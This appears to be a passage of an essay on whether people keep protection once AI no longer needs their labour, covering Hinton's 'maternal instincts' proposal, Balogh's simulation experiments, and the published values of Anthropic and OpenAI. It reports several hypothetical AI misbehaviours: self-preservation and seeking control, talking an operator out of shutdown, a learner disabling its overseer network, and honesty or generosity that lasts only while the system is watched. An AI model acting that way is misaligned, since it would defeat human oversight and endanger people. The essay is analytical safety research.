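The Gulf states raise a different problem for Kulveit and colleagues. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do almost all the private-sector work, yet the secure public jobs and generous benefits go mainly to citizens. These governments need the foreigners' work far more than the citizens'. But employers can replace any one foreign worker, and the state can deport any who make trouble, so these workers, like Hume's imaginary creatures, are useful but can't easily refuse.

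### Whether the ballots would still count

One reply to Drago and Laine is that democracies already support millions of people who don't work. British pensioners, for example, got their fuel payments back in 2025 without threatening to withhold labour. Drago and Laine partly agree, since they think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse.

One counterargument is that retired people's votes count in a society that still needs most of its citizens. A government that ignored an election would face strikes, and it would have to give orders to soldiers who have parents of their own. Kulveit and colleagues note that states now rely on people for taxes, for security forces that can refuse an order, and for officials who use their own judgement in applying the law. AI could provide the revenue, security and administration instead. A retired woman's vote gets some of its force from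 the work of younger people such as her daughter, and it would lose that force if none of them had jobs.

Nobody can check this reply against history, because no society has kept holding elections after its government stopped needing most people as workers or soldiers. Even Norway needs its people, whose work produces the other 70% of state revenue. But democracies and autocracies spend similar amounts on pensions, which makes the reply somewhat more plausible because it suggests that votes may protect people less than they seem to.

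David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He expects governments to restrict protest once work disappears. They can tolerate protest now because most people have jobs and can't block roads all day, but he thinks a state that allowed it on today's terms would collapse if 30% or 40% of the population had nothing else to do. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin drew nearly the opposite conclusion about people with free time, arguing that retirees win large pensions because they have no job to distract them. The difference is that a government today can't suppress retirees without angering workers it depends on.

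Wiblin asked whether people would be safe if they owned the AI systems. Duvenaud answered that English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. His example is better evidence that owners can lose influence than that they end up destitute, because many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations.

If a few people controlled AI, AI systems that refuse to fire on a crowd would be the closest substitute for soldiers who refuse. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, argues that seizing power used to require the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse as well, even if Anthropic gives the order. But whoever trains the model can also train it to stop refusing, so its refusal protects the public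 only if other people can see what the trainers are doing and stop them.

Drago and Laine would rather preserve people's productive leverage than depend on a substitute for it. They want developers to build technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful and spreads control of AI widely.

If AI systems answered to nobody, an election result would bind them only if their makers had built them to respect it or they had reason to fear ignoring it. Revolt, which seems to have helped Omanis, would be hopeless against machines much stronger than people. People's protection would then have to come from what the AI systems valued.

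### Hinton's AI mothers

Where a few people control AI, ordinary kinship would protect their relatives. A thousand controllers who each cared about 150 others would cover 150,000 people, or about 0.002% of humanity. The relatives would have friends of their own to plead for, but affection for a friend's friend's cousin would provide little support.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, has proposed something like kinship for AI systems that need nobody. At a conference in August 2025 he said that developers should give AI "maternal instincts", as Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reported. Hinton's argument goes roughly as follows:

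1. A capable AI system will try to stay in existence and gain control, because both help with almost any other goal.
2. People won't be able to control a system much more intelligent than they are. It could simply talk the person in charge of the off switch out of using it.
3. A mother and her baby are the only known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and this works because evolution made mothers care.
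4. So developers should build AI that cares more about people than about itself.
5. Such a system could rewrite its own code to stop caring, but it wouldn't want to, because it would know that people would suffer.

Hinton told Zhao (2025), in the interview *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that mothers want the best for a disabled child who will never be as clever as they are. An AI mother would therefore protect people who had never contributed anything, which no theory based on exchange can guarantee. If one AI mother turned against humans, Hinton expects the others to restrain it.

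Step 5 is a good reason to think that care would last, but not that it would be the right kind of care, because a system with a slightly wrong idea of what is good for people would protect that idea just as firmly as a correct one.

Step 3 also overstates the strength of humans' position. A baby can get its parents to feed it at night, but it doesn't decide where the family lives. Humans would also be more like AI's aged parents than its babies, because they would have produced something stronger than themselves and have little left to give it. Natural selection explains care for aged parents less well than love for babies. Even love for a disabled child has limits, as the replies to Meltzer's survey showed.

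Other AI researchers disliked the comparison for different reasons. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of computer vision, called it "the wrong way to frame it", and that Hinton admitted the technical details were unclear. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described the proposal as a simplified version of an approach he had long favoured. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun wants systems that can act only to achieve set goals, within built-in guardrails. These would include empathy, simple rules such as not running people over, and submission to humans, which Hinton thinks won't last.

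The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that language models are "interactive fiction" trained to predict what real beings would say, not beings themselves. In *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, Lichtenberg (2026) contrasts this with Hinton's complaint that hardly anyone is working on AI that cares. TechCentral.ie (2026) reports a related argument from the philosopher Paul Thagard that computers lack the biology behind human care. If Marcus and Thagard are right, an AI system couldn't love anyone. But a frail person needs reliable help more than she needs the helper to feel something, so the proposal could survive this objection if developers could produce caring behaviour without the feeling.

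Care from AI systems could do harm even if it kept people supported. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that a good caregiver helps people become capable of running their own lives, whereas current AI systems mostly give people what they want at the moment. People who never had to settle a disagreement or take a risk might gradually lose the ability to care much about anything themselves.

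### What building in care would take

Steven Byrnes, who researches how human social instincts might carry over to AI, calls the technical problem unsolved. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers a future AI that learns from rewards, as a human brain does, with programmers defining the rewards. One reward would come from people's happiness, but on its own it could produce an AI that strapped everyone to tables and gave them heroin. So Byrnes would add a reward for people's approval, which in humans seems to grow into pride in being honest and helpful.

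Two of Byrnes's worries about AI have close parallels among humans. The first is that the machine might care about the wrong things, leaving out some people or lavishing resources on the welfare of teddy bears. The second is that its honesty might depend on at least a slight chance of getting caught, and so disappear once the machine was too powerful for anyone to catch. Byrnes argues both sides of the second worry, noting that people with unchecked power often behave terribly but that Lee Kuan Yew seems to have stayed fairly sane and humble while leading Singapore for some 30 years. Lee still had to win elections, though, so his power was not entirely unchecked. The second worry also applies to any humans who came to control AI.

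*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) describes the most concrete attempt at the proposal so far, though a very small one. Balogh trained neural networks in a simulated world where a few people sometimes get thirsty. A network can bring water to a person called Anna, who thanks it with a reward of 3, or carry on with its own task. If that reward is its only reason to help, the network does better by neglecting Anna whenever its own task is worth more than 3. A penalty of 100 for neglect only raises that threshold to 103, and a penalty of 1,000 raises it to 1,003.

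Like productive leverage, Anna's thanks protect her only until the network has something more rewarding to do. Balogh therefore replaces the penalty with a veto. The network first rules out any action that would harm Anna now or leave no safe way to help her later, then chooses the most rewarding of the remaining actions. The veto works as a commitment because neglecting Anna doesn't become worthwhile, however rewarding the network's own task becomes. Networks with this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes.

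The care had to come from outside. Balogh proves that if nothing in a network's rewards or information depends on what counts as harm to Anna, it will learn exactly the same behaviour whether the programmers label thirst as bad or good. The concern was also easy to misdirect:

- Networks that had learned to help people by name, as Anna and Béla, failed a newcomer called Cili in a quarter to a third of cases. Networks that processed everyone in the same way didn't have this problem.
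- If a voice insisting that everything was fine supplied 37.5% of the training signal, the network came to accept leaving someone thirsty.
- During training, a second network played the mother and stopped harmful actions. If the learner had a switch that turned her off, using it paid unless the reward for helping was worth at least 82% of the reward for its own task.

The world contained only 27 roles, so Balogh's programmers could list every kind of harm in advance. The network also could not tamper with the veto. Hinton's step 5 requires that a network free to remove the veto would keep it, but no general result shows this.

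### What people who control AI might give

People who controlled AI would presumably have ordinary human feelings about those in need, and generosity could become very cheap. Suppose supporting everyone at today's average standard of living would cost as much as the world economy now produces. If AI made the economy a thousand times larger, that support would take 0.1% of output. Duvenaud thinks growth on that scale is possible and agrees that keeping humans alive might cost very little. People in the Dutch experiment with real money gave away far more than 0.1% of their winnings.

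The norm about blame would help too, because nobody could call people lazy for lacking jobs that no longer existed. Past contribution would help less and less, because after two generations without work, almost nobody alive would ever have contributed.

If one or two countries held all the AI systems, most people would also be foreigners to whoever controlled them. Foreign aid gives an idea of how much support norms produce when the recipients can't vote in the country that pays. Rich countries spent about 0.33% of their national income on official aid in 2024, a small fraction of what they spend on public pensions. Some of that aid is meant to buy influence or trade, so the share given out of kindness is even smaller. Still, 0.33% of an economy that had grown a thousandfold would be more than three times the size of today's economy.

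But land and energy wouldn't grow a thousandfold. Duvenaud imagines a family living on an acre that could instead run millions of digital minds, until others come to see this as criminally wasteful. Drago and Laine add in *The Intelligence Curse* that competition has no natural stopping point, so a country that taxed its AI companies to support people might fall behind one that didn't. Both problems would make supporting people more expensive just when those people had less power to insist on it.

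### The values that developers publish

AI developers have begun to publish the norms they want their models to follow. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to care about the people it works with and others its actions affect, and to give weight to protecting vulnerable groups. Anthropic doesn't make this care depend on what anyone produces. It also strictly forbids Claude from helping to "kill or disempower" humanity, as Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reported.

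That prohibition limits what Claude may do but doesn't oblige it to support anybody. Claude works mainly for the companies and individuals who use it. If it negotiates on someone's behalf, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate towards the other side, but not to represent their interests. People who couldn't afford their own AI system might therefore deal with many that treat them considerately but work for someone else.

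The legal scholar Yuval Shany criticises Anthropic for addressing Claude's constitution primarily to Claude. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, he argues that the document underplays the effects on individuals and on humanity as a whole. Anthropic notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.

In its Model Spec, OpenAI instead tells its models to follow people's instructions within set limits and not to pursue further goals of their own. This guards against AI systems that are accountable to nobody, but leaves other people more exposed to whoever gives the instructions. A model that acted out of its own care for people could protect them from its owners, but would be much harder to correct if its idea of care turned out to be wrong. As a compromise, Anthropic allows Claude to refuse to take part in something it thinks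 is seriously wrong, but not to sabotage legitimate attempts to correct it or shut it down.

### Tests with partners who can't repay

No published experiment seems to test directly whether an AI model keeps supporting a partner who is no longer useful to it. No one appears to have tested whether models keep promises to people who can no longer reward or punish them when doing so is against the models' interests, or whether models give old or disabled people less because those people produce less.

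Some older experiments come fairly close. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split, so a selfish player keeps everything. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues reported in 2024 that when ChatGPT's choices in this and similar games differed from typical human players' choices, they tended to be more generous and cooperative. But its choices changed when the researchers described the same game differently. The money was also imaginary, so the model lost nothing by giving it away.

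A model's choices can also favor some people over others in ways that no developer asked for. In early 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose between many pairs of outcomes. Its answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Answers to forced choices like these can depend heavily on the wording, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The study compared nationalities, but researchers could use the same method to compare how a model values a 30-year-old worker and an 80-year-old retiree, or a person who can work and a person who never will.

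A better experiment would give the model something to lose. An AI agent could earn computing time by working with a partner, promise the partner a share of its later earnings, and then be told that the partner can no longer work. Only some partners would still be able to complain to a supervisor. If the agent kept its promise only to those partners, it would be responding to their leverage rather than honoring a commitment.

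Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how far more capable systems would behave. Current models rely on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so no test can observe one that doesn't need humans. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and a selfish system that knew people were watching would have a strong reason to act generously. Byrnes worries about honesty that depends on a slight chance of getting caught, and a laboratory can't reproduce the conditions in which that worry applies.
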